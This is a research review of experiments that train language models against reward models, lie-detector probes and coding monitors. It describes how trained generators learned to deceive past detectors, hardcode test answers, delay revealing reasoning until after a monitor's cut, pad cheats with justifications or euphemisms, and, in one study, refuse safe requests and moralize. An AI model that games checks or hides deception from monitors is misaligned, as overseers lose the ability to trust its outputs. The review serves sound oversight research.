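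Suppose three reward models score the earlier generator, which has 5% undetected lies. All three give truthful answers a score of 1, but two give the undetected lies 2 and the third gives them −1. The lies then average 1, the same as truthful answers, so plain averaging gives no bonus for lying and the lies end up at 6.7%. The pessimistic reward for the lies is about −0.73, and at β = 0.25 they almost disappear. But if all three models give the lies 2, there is no disagreement to penalize, and the lies reach 80% as before.

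The judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared mistake of this kind. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary amount to the true quality of each response and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error. The scores don't change, so only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases. Pessimism gives the lowest score extra influence, so it can also do harm if one member wrongly gives truthful answers low scores.

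Disagreement between reward models is also a poor guide to quality on ordinary text. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only −0.05 between two models' disagreement and the gold score on such text, compared with −0.70 on responses designed to fool one of the models. An uncertainty penalty therefore seems more useful against strange text than for choosing between normal answers.

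### Training on the failures

Bukharin and colleagues produced the deceptive responses by training an attacker with a reward for responses that the target reward model rated highly and a second reward model rated very low. The attacker found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attack had worked in 79% to 100% of the cases they checked, depending on the target.

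Ordinary over-optimization did much less damage. When the researchers trained a generator on the same reward models for longer than was useful, the attack worked in only 18% to 24% of cases, because many of the responses were still good apart from minor quirks. A generator trained only to score well may therefore be much less dangerous than one trained to find a monitor's mistakes.

To repair a reward model, researchers added about 1,000 training pairs that ranked a normal response above an attack, then retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Generators trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, with about three times as much computation. Adding many more attacks made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to one another. The method also misses any response that fools both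 reward models.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models on several kinds of attack at once. In the first three rows of the table, the attacker had up to 512 steps to edit a worse response so that it outscored the better one. In the last row, an attack succeeded if an unrelated sentence raised the score of a good response.

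| Attack | Ordinary reward model | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Character and word scrambling | 93% | 63% |
| Word-piece swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95% | 65% |
| Plausible word swaps | 99% | 97% |
| Adding an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The plausible swaps still nearly always worked, though they took an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Protection against edits often didn't carry over to inserted sentences. The trained reward models helped slightly in reinforcement learning. A language model rated the resulting generators better in about 46% of comparisons and the ordinary ones better in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The resulting generators also drifted less from the reference model.

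### How far a probe resembles a reward model

Like a reward model, a probe with frozen weights is a fixed, learned stand-in for something that is hard to check. The arithmetic is also similar. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *IR³* that the last step of a reward model is usually linear, with the score equal to w · h + b. They use this linearity to split a reconstructed reward into the contributions of separate features and find the ones that are unusually strong in exploited responses. The same method should work on a probe if someone has already collected examples of evasion.

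Training a reward model usually adjusts all its layers, while fitting a probe leaves the observer's layers unchanged. Rathmayr and colleagues' compressed probe has only 512 weights to fit, so it has less room to memorize oddities of its training texts. But it can't learn to ignore a misleading feature if the observer's activations mix that feature with the useful signal. Gao and colleagues found that small proxies are easier to exploit, but they changed the size of the whole model, so their result doesn't show which effect is larger. The size of the observer may matter more than the number of weights in the probe.

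Several probes on one observer would share its blind spots. Reward models have a similar problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work in which ensembles of linear heads on a shared model were easier to exploit than ensembles that also adapted the model itself. Using several observers might help more, as a later section discusses.

A probe's target is also narrower than human preference. Whether an article supports a claim usually has a definite answer, and a truthful summary can score well without tricks. Human preference has no upper limit, so training can always push a generator toward a slightly more pleasing response. A narrow target may therefore make honesty easier to learn, but it also leaves most of the generator's task to other rewards, any of which might reinforce an undetected lie.

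How the score enters the reward may matter as much as the probe itself. Under a pass-or-fail rule, pushing the score far past the threshold does not increase the reward. A reward based on the raw score would keep rising as the score fell, and O'Neill and colleagues' probe gave its lowest scores to repetitive text. A generator trained on that score might learn to repeat itself, whether or not it made false claims.

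## Training a generator against a probe on frozen weights

Three teams have trained generators with a probe on frozen weights, so each generator could affect its score only through its text. In one experiment, more than 85% of the generator's answers became deceptive under some settings. In another, the generator invented fewer facts. In the third, the generator got better at writing exercises for other models, but most of its programming exercises ended up being about sorting.

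### A reward for lies that pass

Cundy and Gleave note that a human reviewer who doesn't know the facts may prefer a confident lie to an awkward truth. An expert would notice the lie but costs more, so a developer could run a lie detector on every answer and pay experts to check only the flagged ones. They call this SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors) and ask whether it makes a generator honest or teaches it to fool the detector.

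Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples written by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each example gives an AI assistant some facts, at least one of them embarrassing, followed by a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an educational app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and adds that usage is up 12%. An answer counts as deceptive only if the facts in the prompt directly contradict it.

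The detector is a logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B's middle-layer activations at the last token. Cundy and Gleave fitted it on 2,925 examples and set its threshold with another 325. They kept 3,250 examples for testing and used the remaining 58,500 to train the generator. The generator starts as the same Llama model, but the detector always uses the original model's activations.

The detector influences the generator indirectly. In each pair, the truthful answer gets a reward of 1, while the lie gets 2 if the detector misses it and −1 if the detector flags it. A random draw then picks the winner, with odds set by the Bradley–Terry formula. An undetected lie beats the truth with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A flagged lie wins with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%, although the paper gives 5%.

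The generator first learns to imitate the winning answers. Cundy and Gleave then compare two training methods. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reward model learns to predict the winners, the generator writes eight answers to each prompt, and training favors those the reward model scores above the group's average. This is on-policy training, because the generator learns from its own answers. In DPO (direct preference optimization), the generator learns directly from the fixed pairs, without generating answers during training.

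### The same detector can produce honesty or lying

With GRPO, the generator lied in more than 85% of its answers when the detector's true positive rate (TPR) was below roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO, it lied in fewer than 25% of its answers at realistic TPRs. The original Llama model lied about 22% of the time. The table shows three of the trained generators, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Training method | Detector's TPR during training | Deceptive answers afterwards |
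|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The generator in the first row must have learned to favor the kinds of lies that pass the probe, because lying at random would have earned less reward than telling the truth. At a TPR of 70%, a lie picked at random from the dataset has an expected reward of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, compared with 1 for the truth. Random lies have a higher expected reward than the truth only if the TPR is below one third. DPO gave the generator little chance to learn which lies pass, and under DPO lying rose gradually as the TPR fell, roughly in line with how often lies were the preferred response in the data.

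The detector was very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.993, and the runs differed mainly in its threshold. It caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, and about 91% at 1%. With 58,500 truthful answers, those rates produce about 59 and 585 false alarms. Whether the developer accepts roughly 530 extra reviews of honest answers could therefore determine whether the generator ends up honest.

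The KL penalty also mattered, mainly at the lower TPR. At a TPR of about 68%, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty coefficient β was below 0.05, and raising β reduced lying toward zero. At a β of 0.001, every answer followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". At a TPR of about 91%, β made much less difference, and with DPO it made no significant difference.

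A high TPR worked well even though an undetected lie always earned more reward than the truth. At the default β of 0.1, the extra reward of 1 should multiply the odds of an undetected lie by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reward model had learned the intended rewards exactly and training had reached its optimum, the generator would have lied almost all the time even at a TPR of 99%.

The scarcity of undetected lies in the reward model's training data seems to have prevented this by keeping the model from learning what they had in common. Cundy and Gleave also trained a reward model on the exact reward of every answer instead of just the winner of each pair. It recognized about 55% of undetected lies when the detector's TPR was 70%, about 35% when it was 88%, and almost none near 100%. Generators trained with this model stayed deceptive up to a higher TPR than with the ordinary one. The good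 results at high TPRs are real, but they depend partly on the reward model's failure to learn which lies go undetected, and a reward model that learns faster could undo them.

### What the evasive answers looked like

Almost all the answers from the generator that lied 93% of the time scored below the threshold the detector used in training. However, many of them scored far above honest answers to the same prompts. A lower threshold would have caught these lies but also raised more false alarms. These lies were therefore undetectable only in the weakest of the three senses, which is passing one monitor at one setting.

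In one example of how large the gap can be, an AI system runs a virtual museum and has made up an exhibit about a company, PioneerTech, reaching net-zero emissions. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. The table converts the published probabilities into the score s.

| Answer | Accuracy | Score s |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answer from the dataset | True | −17.8 |
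| Trained generator: nobody has verified the claims, which come from the company's public goals | Partly true | −13.0 |
| Trained generator: the goals are part of verified strategies, so no independent check is required | False | −7.4 |
| Trained generator: the exhibit uses verified data and needs no further check | False | −2.0 |
| Deceptive answer from the dataset | False | 11.7 |

In their main comparisons, Cundy and Gleave count an answer as detected only if its probability is above 99.9%, which is a score of about 6.9. All three of the generator's answers score well below that. A threshold of −10 would flag the two false answers but not the truthful one, though other honest answers may score higher.

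The detector responded to more than surface style. It still gave a probability of lying above 99.9% when Cundy and Gleave rewrote a lie from the dataset as a poem, and 99.98% when they translated it into Russian. But the probability fell to 7% when they wrote a lie by hand using words common in truthful answers, such as "unfortunately". They don't report fitting a new probe to the generator's evasive answers, so it is unclear whether those answers would also have evaded a retrained probe.

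### Larger models and a stricter judge

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same organization, FAR.AI, repeated the experiment at much larger scale, using Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. The researchers adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15, because different models trained with the same β drift by different amounts.

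At a TPR of 99%, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest. The trend was weaker at low TPRs, and the largest model had only one run per setting. Part of the improvement with model size comes from the models' starting points, since before this training the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Even so, undetected lies did not become more common with model size at high TPRs, as they could have if larger reward models had learned the detector's mistakes more quickly.

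Lying also rose less steeply than before as the TPR fell. The 70% to 75% threshold therefore probably reflects the first experiment's settings, and other developers shouldn't rely on it.

The follow-up found a weakness in how the first experiment counted lies. Both studies used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was deceptive, but only the follow-up's instructions covered misleading omissions. For a generator trained at a TPR of 70%, the deception rate was 57.5% under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. A human annotator reviewed the 33 answers that GPT-4o judged differently under the two sets of instructions and agreed with the new judgment on 28. In one of these cases, a museum curator asks whether the collection is ready for a gala, and the generator praises a new desk but leaves out that a prized Ming vase is probably a fake.

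Before training, the two sets of instructions had differed by only 6.5 percentage points, and the annotator sided with the new ones far less often. So training seems to have moved the generator toward omissions and euphemisms, which the old judge often missed. The original 85% figure may therefore be too low.

Some of these answers would also go undetected at a lower threshold. In another example from Hollinsworth and colleagues, an activist asks how well she has prepared a protest, and the AI system has information that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. One generator's answer covered police patrols and counterprotesters but not the leak, and the detector gave it a 0.09% probability of being a lie. A more honest generator's answer disclosed the leak and got 0.43%. Any threshold low enough to flag the evasive answer would also flag the honest one.

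The detector was much worse at catching lies that the models told without being instructed to deceive. Among answers collected from the models themselves, it scored an uninstructed lie above a truthful answer to the same question 53% to 72% of the time, depending on the model and the detector's training data. At the threshold in use, it flagged 9% of uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter one. Many of these lies were subtle, and some disclosed nearly as much as the truthful answer. Even so, a developer who measures a TPR of 99% on instructed lies might be training a generator against a detector with a far lower TPR on uninstructed ones.

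Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a version without the experts, which is closer to an automatic monitor. Every flagged answer got a reward of −1, even if it was honest. Cundy and Gleave had seen lying increase again in an early trial of this version at TPRs above 90%, where false alarms become common. Hollinsworth and colleagues' follow-up didn't reproduce the increase, even when the detector flagged about half of all honest answers. Undetected lies made up roughly 10% to 20% of answers at TPRs of 90% or more, about the same as with experts.

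The penalty affected style in some cases. The smallest Qwen generator began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", one of the words that had helped the handwritten lie fool the earlier detector. Many of these answers were truthful, so the generator had apparently learned that the word earned a high reward whether or not the answer was a lie.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues connected the probe to the reward more directly, and their generator became more accurate. They trained Gemma 3 12B to correct invented facts in its own long answers about subjects such as law, biology and history. Their system used four probes, but only two affected the reward.

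The two monitoring probes find factual claims and estimate which are false. When a claim looks false, the generator decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short note. Two reward probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, then estimate whether the note has dealt with the error. During training, these reward probes use the frozen starting model. Training directly rewarded the generator for satisfying the reward probes, but not for getting false claims past the monitoring probes.

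The reward is the probe's score multiplied by two other scores, one for the note's readability and one for staying on topic, so a note that scores high on the probe but is gibberish gets very little reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, had labeled the examples used to fit the probes. Computing the rewards with Gemini would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, by the researchers' estimate, while the probes cost about $3,800.

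The complete system reduced invented claims by 58%. That figure combines three effects:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained generator invents less to begin with | 10 |
| Notes inserted into the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Notes repair the errors they address | 13 |

To get the full 58% reduction, the system also had to write 32 notes for each suspect claim and use the reward probes to choose the best one. Much of the benefit doesn't require training, since the untrained Gemma model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted notes. The fairly modest 10-point gain is the best measure of how training changed the generator's ordinary writing.

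A generator could achieve such a gain by saying less, so Prasad and colleagues counted its factual claims. When neither generator inserted notes, the trained one made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained generator's answer 50.9% of the time, which suggests that overall quality hadn't changed much. Scores on standard benchmarks were also similar.

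Choosing the best of many notes, another way to optimize against the probes, also improved the results. The share of successful notes kept rising up to 256 attempts per claim, a KL of about 4.5 by the best-of-n formula. If the probes had serious weaknesses that the generator could easily find, the success rate should have started to fall.

These checks share a weakness because Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, using much the same prompts. A false correction that Gemini wrongly accepted would count as a success in both training and the final grading. The researchers also audited results by hand, which makes a large hidden problem less likely. The monitor caught only 56% of invented claims in the final test, and the generator mishandled 42% of those.

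Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning to correct errors was easier than learning to fool the probes, though they add that this could plausibly change with further optimization. The share of successful corrections was still rising when training ended after 360 steps, so the generator may not have reached the point where exploiting the probes becomes more worthwhile.

### A generator that writes exercises

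The third experiment does not involve lying, but its results are easier to check. Developers often train models on exercises with verifiable answers, and the most useful are those a model solves some of the time. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, trained a generator to write such exercises. A probe on a frozen copy of the generator predicted whether another model, the solver, would succeed in one to three of eight attempts. After training, the researchers ran the solver on the exercises to measure how often it succeeded.

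With a small solver, the share of programming exercises in the target range rose from 10% to 20%, which is impressive given that the probe's balanced accuracy was only about 0.65. Rewarding the generator based on the solver's actual attempts raised the share only to 14%, perhaps because the outcome of eight attempts is noisy.

The reward was the probe's raw score, with no upper limit, and the generator became repetitive. Sorting problems rose to about 74% of exercises, whereas the most common topic before training made up 32%. Rewarding the lower of two probes' scores reduced this only to 69%. A weaker KL penalty made the exercises more useful but less varied, and on math problems a β of 0.02 led to complete collapse.

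Wolf and colleagues then collected exercises that the probe had wrongly rated as useful and fitted a second probe to reject them. A generator trained only on this second probe largely abandoned sorting and turned to simple text-manipulation exercises. Nearly all of them ran correctly, but only 1.8% were in the target range, and the solver got 89% of them right on every attempt. The generator had clearly satisfied the frozen probe while failing at the real task. Combining the two probes worked much better, with 15% of exercises in the target range and hardly more repetition than before training. Wolf and colleagues ran each of these variants only once.

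In the hardest test, a 27-billion-parameter generator had to introduce bugs into real software. On unfamiliar projects, the share of bugs in the target difficulty range doubled from 9.8% to 19.6%, though the first figure represents only 6 of 61 bugs. The share the solver never fixed rose from 18% to 61%. The probe had apparently learned to recognize difficult bugs better than moderately difficult ones, and training made many bugs harder than intended.

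### Why the outcomes differ

The most important difference is probably the reward for an undetected falsehood. Cundy and Gleave designed their experiment so that an undetected falsehood received more reward than the truth. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, a false correction that fooled the probe received about the same reward as a true one, so the reward didn't favor false corrections. Their generator could also easily get a reward honestly by retracting any claim it was unsure of.

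In a third study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write short biographies. The reward depended on accuracy, quality and the number of facts, so the model could gain by making things up even though the reward didn't directly assign points to lies. A basic probe penalty didn't reduce the inventions at all. The probe had caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the generator's training.

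That probe was a self-probe, so changes in the generator's activations may explain part of the drop. In coding tasks, Wong and colleagues separated the effect of changed activations from that of changed outputs by also applying the probe to the frozen starting model's activations. In every run with a probe penalty, the generator first learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed, and only later shifted its activations. Freezing the observer prevents the activation shift from affecting the probe, but the generator can still learn to cheat in ways the probe misses.

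Probe accuracy explains the differences between experiments much less well. Training against the most accurate probe, with an AUROC of 0.993, produced the most dishonest generator, while training against a probe barely better than guessing doubled the supply of useful exercises. Accuracy matters most when a falsehood the probe misses earns a bonus, as the effect of the probe's true positive rate on lying shows.

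The length of training doesn't explain the different results either. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs covered 150,000 answers in batches of 512, or about 290 batches, compared with 360 steps for Prasad and colleagues. The first generator learned to lie and the second to correct itself over a similar number of updates, though the updates differed in size. Much longer training might still turn a good result into a bad one, particularly where the reward has no upper limit.

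### An observer from another model family

In most of these experiments, the observer was a frozen copy of the generator. Wolf and colleagues also used the probe on the frozen Qwen model to train generators based on two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, without adjusting any settings. This is the closest published experiment to the case of an unrelated observer, although the probe measures difficulty rather than falsehood.

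The share of useful programming exercises from the Mistral generator rose from 5.2% to 9.6%, but the probe may have contributed very little. The share of exercises that ran correctly also rose, from 39.6% to 67.4%, and a separate automatic check rewarded that. Among the exercises that ran, the useful share rose only from about 13% to 14%. The math results are better evidence that the generator learned from the probe. The share of useful math exercises rose from 7.4% to 26.4%, counting only exercises whose answers two other models agreed on, though the exercises also became less varied. The Phi generator improved less on programming. At least for Mistral on math, a generator can apparently learn from a probe on an unrelated model, so a generator could probably also learn to exploit one.

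An unrelated observer model may miss different falsehoods than a frozen copy of the generator would. The frozen copy starts with the same factual errors as the generator, while an unrelated model may not share them, at least where its training data were different.

A generator's tricks of wording may fool other observers even when its factual mistakes don't. In three of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the generator trained against a Qwen model that judged its text, and that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges from other families, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34%. These were prompted judges rather than probes, and their shared instructions may have given them the same blind spots. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a second observer will catch a generator trained to get past the first.

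An unrelated observer's probe also needs suitable training examples. The original DolusChat detector was trained on text from other companies' models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues applied such a detector to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high TPRs. Training the detector on the model's own answers largely fixed this for the 70-billion-parameter model, at least up to a TPR of 90%. An observer from another family would probably also need labeled examples from the generator it will check. Otherwise the developer may have to raise the threshold to limit false alarms, which lowers the TPR and can recreate the conditions under which Cundy and Gleave's generator learned to lie.

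## Training against monitors in coding tasks

Programming is a convenient setting for studying how a monitor affects a generator in training, because anyone can check a program by running it, whereas deciding whether a summary is faithful takes judgment. Suppose a task asks for a function that adds up the cubes of the first n odd numbers, and supplies one test, which expects 28 for n = 2. The generator can pass by writing a formula that works for every n or a function that always returns 28. Only the formula passes a hidden test for n = 3, where the correct result is 153.

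Programmers call this trick hardcoding. It is a simple form of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models, although its definition includes copying a solution from memory. A hardcoded function is also a kind of false claim, because the generator presents it as a solution.

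### Four possible outcomes

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) used tasks like the one above, which reward the generator for passing a visible test. They subtracted from this reward a penalty based on a deception probe, and tested whether the generator would become honest or learn to get past the probe.

Theirs is a self-probe, fitted on short conversations in which a model says, for example, that the sky is blue or that it is green. After each statement they added a question about whether the answer was truthful and the reply "Yes", and the probe uses the activations at that "Yes". To see why a text had passed, they also ran the original model on it and checked the probe's score there. The two scores separate four outcomes:

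| Outcome | What the generator writes | Score on the trained generator | Score on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A general solution | Low | Low |
| Blatant deception | A hardcoded answer | High | High |
| Obfuscated activations | A hardcoded answer | Low | High |
| Obfuscated policy | A hardcoded answer plus text that lowers the score | Low | Low |

The last column shows what a frozen copy of the generator would detect as an outside observer. A generator with obfuscated activations evades only the self-probe, since the frozen copy still gives the same text a high score. To get a hardcoded answer past the frozen copy, the generator has to change what it writes, which makes it an obfuscated policy. Different texts might evade an observer from another model family.

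The evasive text came in several types. One generator argued that hardcoding was acceptable, another surrounded its code with praise, and a third openly admitted that its code was a hack. The deception probe's low score for the third isn't clearly a mistake, because a reader who sees the admission isn't deceived, but the code is still useless. A developer who wants to stop cheating would need a probe for cheating rather than deception.

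Obfuscated policies appeared when the researchers used the probe penalty. Raising the probe and KL penalties together produced more honest generators, and training with a KL coefficient of 0.1 produced honest ones reliably. Those generators performed about as well as generators trained without the incentive to hardcode. A plausible explanation is that the probe penalty removes the advantage of plain hardcoding, while the KL penalty discourages adding the unusual text that would hide it. It is less clear how far this extends beyond the tested settings. The conference abstract of *The Obfuscation Atlas* states that strong enough penalties "reliably" yield honesty, while the version on FAR.AI's page for the paper uses the more cautious "can yield".

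### Self-probes that drift

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their cases of "obfuscated activations" arose from drift, although the name suggests that the generator learned to hide something from the probe. Training changed the activations until the old probe no longer fit them, with or without a probe penalty. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports similar drift in a different setting, where probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can therefore drop while the bad behavior continues, and tests refitting the probe after every update.

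Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't calculate how to change the activations to lower a given text's score, so Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the penalty creates an incentive only for obfuscated policies.

The evidence is mixed. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared training that uses the score only as a reward with training that also pushes directly on the activations. The original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 with the direct push, but stayed at 0.87 or above when the score was only a reward. Wong and colleagues, however, found that an ordinary reward penalty shifted the activations mainly at and near the layer that their probe read. An early layer hardly changed, and later layers moved slightly in the opposite direction. There is no obvious reason why general drift would be concentrated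 around the monitored layer.

Drift can also damage a self-probe when the generator never cheats. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, the generator never cheated, but a sensitive probe flagged about 60% of its answers early in training. These false alarms gradually disappeared, but the probe also became worse at detecting cheating, which the generator's output would not have revealed. The share of known cheats from other runs that the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%.

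An outside observer with frozen weights avoids these problems, whichever explanation is right. Other studies show that training can lower a model's self-probe scores without removing the monitored behavior, and that some probe designs resist this better than others.

### The same low score with very different behavior

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, adapted the same coding tasks for Llama 3.1 8B and had it write out its reasoning before the code. Their main result comes from two monitors that use no activations. Both test whether the generator's answer is fixed early, as it can be when the generator hardcodes. Each monitor cuts the reasoning short, has the generator write code from the shortened reasoning, and checks whether that code matches the generator's final answer. One monitor cuts at five points and the other only a quarter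 of the way through. A score near 1 means the answer was fixed early.

Zhou and Tao trained three generators against each monitor, varying only the random seed. In the table, a cheating answer passes the visible test but fails a hidden one. Answers that are in neither column failed the visible test.

| Monitor | Median score after training | Cheating answers | Answers that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
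| None | 1 | 98% | 0% |
| Five cuts, first run | 0 | 16% | 42% |
| Five cuts, second run | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| Five cuts, third run | 0 | 88% | 3% |
| One cut, first run | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| One cut, second run | 0 | 13% | 30% |
| One cut, third run | 0 | 9% | 34% |

Average scores were no better as a guide. Among the generators trained against one cut, the one that cheated most, in 93% of its answers, had the lowest average score, at 0.02. The other two averaged 0.13 and 0.15.

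In the cheating runs, the generator began with generic planning and put off anything that revealed its answer until after the cut. The reward made this easy to learn because it penalized only answers that settled earlier than their group's average, so it always favored delay. Three runs per monitor are enough to show that a score of zero can occur with either kind of behavior, but too few to show how often each occurs. The KL coefficient was also only 0.0001, a setting at which cheating had been common in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments.

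The third monitor was a probe on the generator's own activations at layer 29, but its results can't show how well activation probes work. Zhou and Tao had tested the probe at the end of the code, where its AUROC was 0.775. During training, the software applied it after an added question about truthfulness, where its score was about one billionth from the first step. All three generators ended up cheating in at least 95% of their answers. An outside observer could fail in the same way if the documents it scored during the generator's training were laid out differently from those used to test it.

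### Why simple penalties failed

Wong and colleagues used more conventional monitors. Their generator, Qwen3-4B, solved programming problems and could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. It earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. The monitor was either a self-probe fitted on unrelated examples of deception or a prompted judge, Qwen3 235B, which was given only the text. With either monitor, cheating became the dominant behavior in most of the ten runs.

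The generator added more justification to its cheats when the judge monitored it. Explanations followed the code in 29% of cheats, up from 5% in unmonitored runs, and printed test results with labels appeared in 21%, up from 5%. These features explain only a little of the judge's failure, because each had a correlation of only about −0.03 with the judge's accuracy on cheats.

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, to separate the effect of a monitor's accuracy from the effect of the kind of mistakes it makes. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

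With an accuracy of a, a cheat earns 3.5 − 3a on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and also suffers some false alarms, so it earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 3(1 − a)

When the monitor is 90% accurate, a cheat is worth 0.8 points and an honest attempt 1.25. At 70%, a cheat is worth 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. By this calculation, an honest attempt is worth more than a cheat only if the accuracy is above about 83%. Even the 70% simulation matched or beat the real monitors, which is a poor sign for them.

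A monitor's random mistakes are less harmful because every cheat has the same chance of escaping detection, however the generator words it, so the generator can't learn to cause them. A real monitor misses particular kinds of text, and the generator can learn to write more of those kinds. This is a serious problem for an outside observer with frozen weights, because a text that escapes once will escape every time. The simulated monitors aren't a practical fix, since they require the true labels that a monitor is supposed to replace.

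Better training examples helped the self-probe suppress cheating. Wong and colleagues let three unmonitored generators learn to cheat, then fitted a new self-probe on their answers. This probe suppressed cheating in repeats of those three runs and in seven new ones. In the new runs, the activations still shifted at least as much as with the original probe.

A more capable judge also helped, although tests before training didn't predict this. In those tests, Qwen3 235B was 86% accurate and the larger GLM 5.1 was 85% accurate. After training, the generator monitored by GLM solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for the one monitored by Qwen. Letting the judge reason before answering made Qwen more accurate by the end of training but made GLM less accurate.

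### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

Cheating can survive training even if the monitor detects it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B with a self-probe and varied the size of the penalty. A solution earned 1 point for passing the visible tests and lost up to λ points, depending on the probe's score. Without a monitor, 82% to 91% of passing solutions were cheats. With λ at 2 or 10, the share was 1% to 5%, but with λ at 0.5 it was 81%. At that setting, a cheat that the probe detects with complete confidence still earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns nothing. The generator has no need to evade the monitor. (The prompt told it to pass the tests by any means necessary and allowed hardcoding, so cheating was especially easy to learn.)

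Wong and colleagues saw the same pattern with weak penalties. But with a strong penalty, which rose smoothly with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed. In those runs, the generator stopped solving problems and wrote trivial or empty programs that got low probe scores.

They also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. With a probe, this prevented the shift in activations, but the generator could still learn cheats that the probe missed. Even when they used perfect labels to choose which answers to drop, cheating remained in four of ten runs. The labels covered only successful cheats, so training kept answers in which the generator rewrote the tests but still failed, or rewrote them and also solved the problem.

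Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. The original generator solved about 20% of the standard problems and 49% of an easier set. Without a monitor, cheating took over in every run on the standard set but in only 60% of runs on the easier set. This fits the calculation above, because an honest attempt is worth more when it is more likely to succeed.

### Monitors that see only the text

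Wong and colleagues had their clearest success against invented facts with a text-only judge. In their biography task, the reward gave extra weight to detail, and the basic judge didn't reduce hallucination. A more capable judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier subjects, cut the share of hallucinated biographies by 86 percentage points, compared with 9 for the best self-probe.

Factual accuracy improved less. With the better judge, a reference text from Wikipedia supported 32% of the claims, compared with 11% without a monitor and 23% before training. Removing the extra reward for detail worked better than monitoring and raised support to 49%.

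Fel and colleagues used something closer to a probe on an outside observer. Their generator, Qwen3.5-9B, had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It was given only a range for the target, and the exact number was in a file it was not allowed to open. With ordinary training, it went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it every time. The researchers then penalized it using a direction in the activations of a frozen Qwen3.6-35B, which processed the generator's text separately. The paper elsewhere calls this scorer a frozen base model, so its identity is slightly unclear. With the penalty, the generator almost stopped opening the file and learned to solve nearly every problem without it.

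The gain in honesty carried over to chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file. The generator trained with the frozen observer solved 71% of them honestly, compared with 48% to 60% for generators trained with their own activations and 26% before training.

This is encouraging, but the task favored the observer. Opening a file requires a visible command, which is harder to disguise than a false sentence. The target was also always the lowest number in the range, so once the generator learned this, it could earn the full reward without cheating. The observer was a separate, larger model, but it came from the same Qwen series as the generator.

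In another experiment, Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model to discourage harmful answers. A separate grader's harm score fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 on two models, but the trained models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With longer training, the answers turned into moralizing passages or repeated refusals. The monitor correctly gave these answers low scores because they weren't harmful, though they weren't very useful either.

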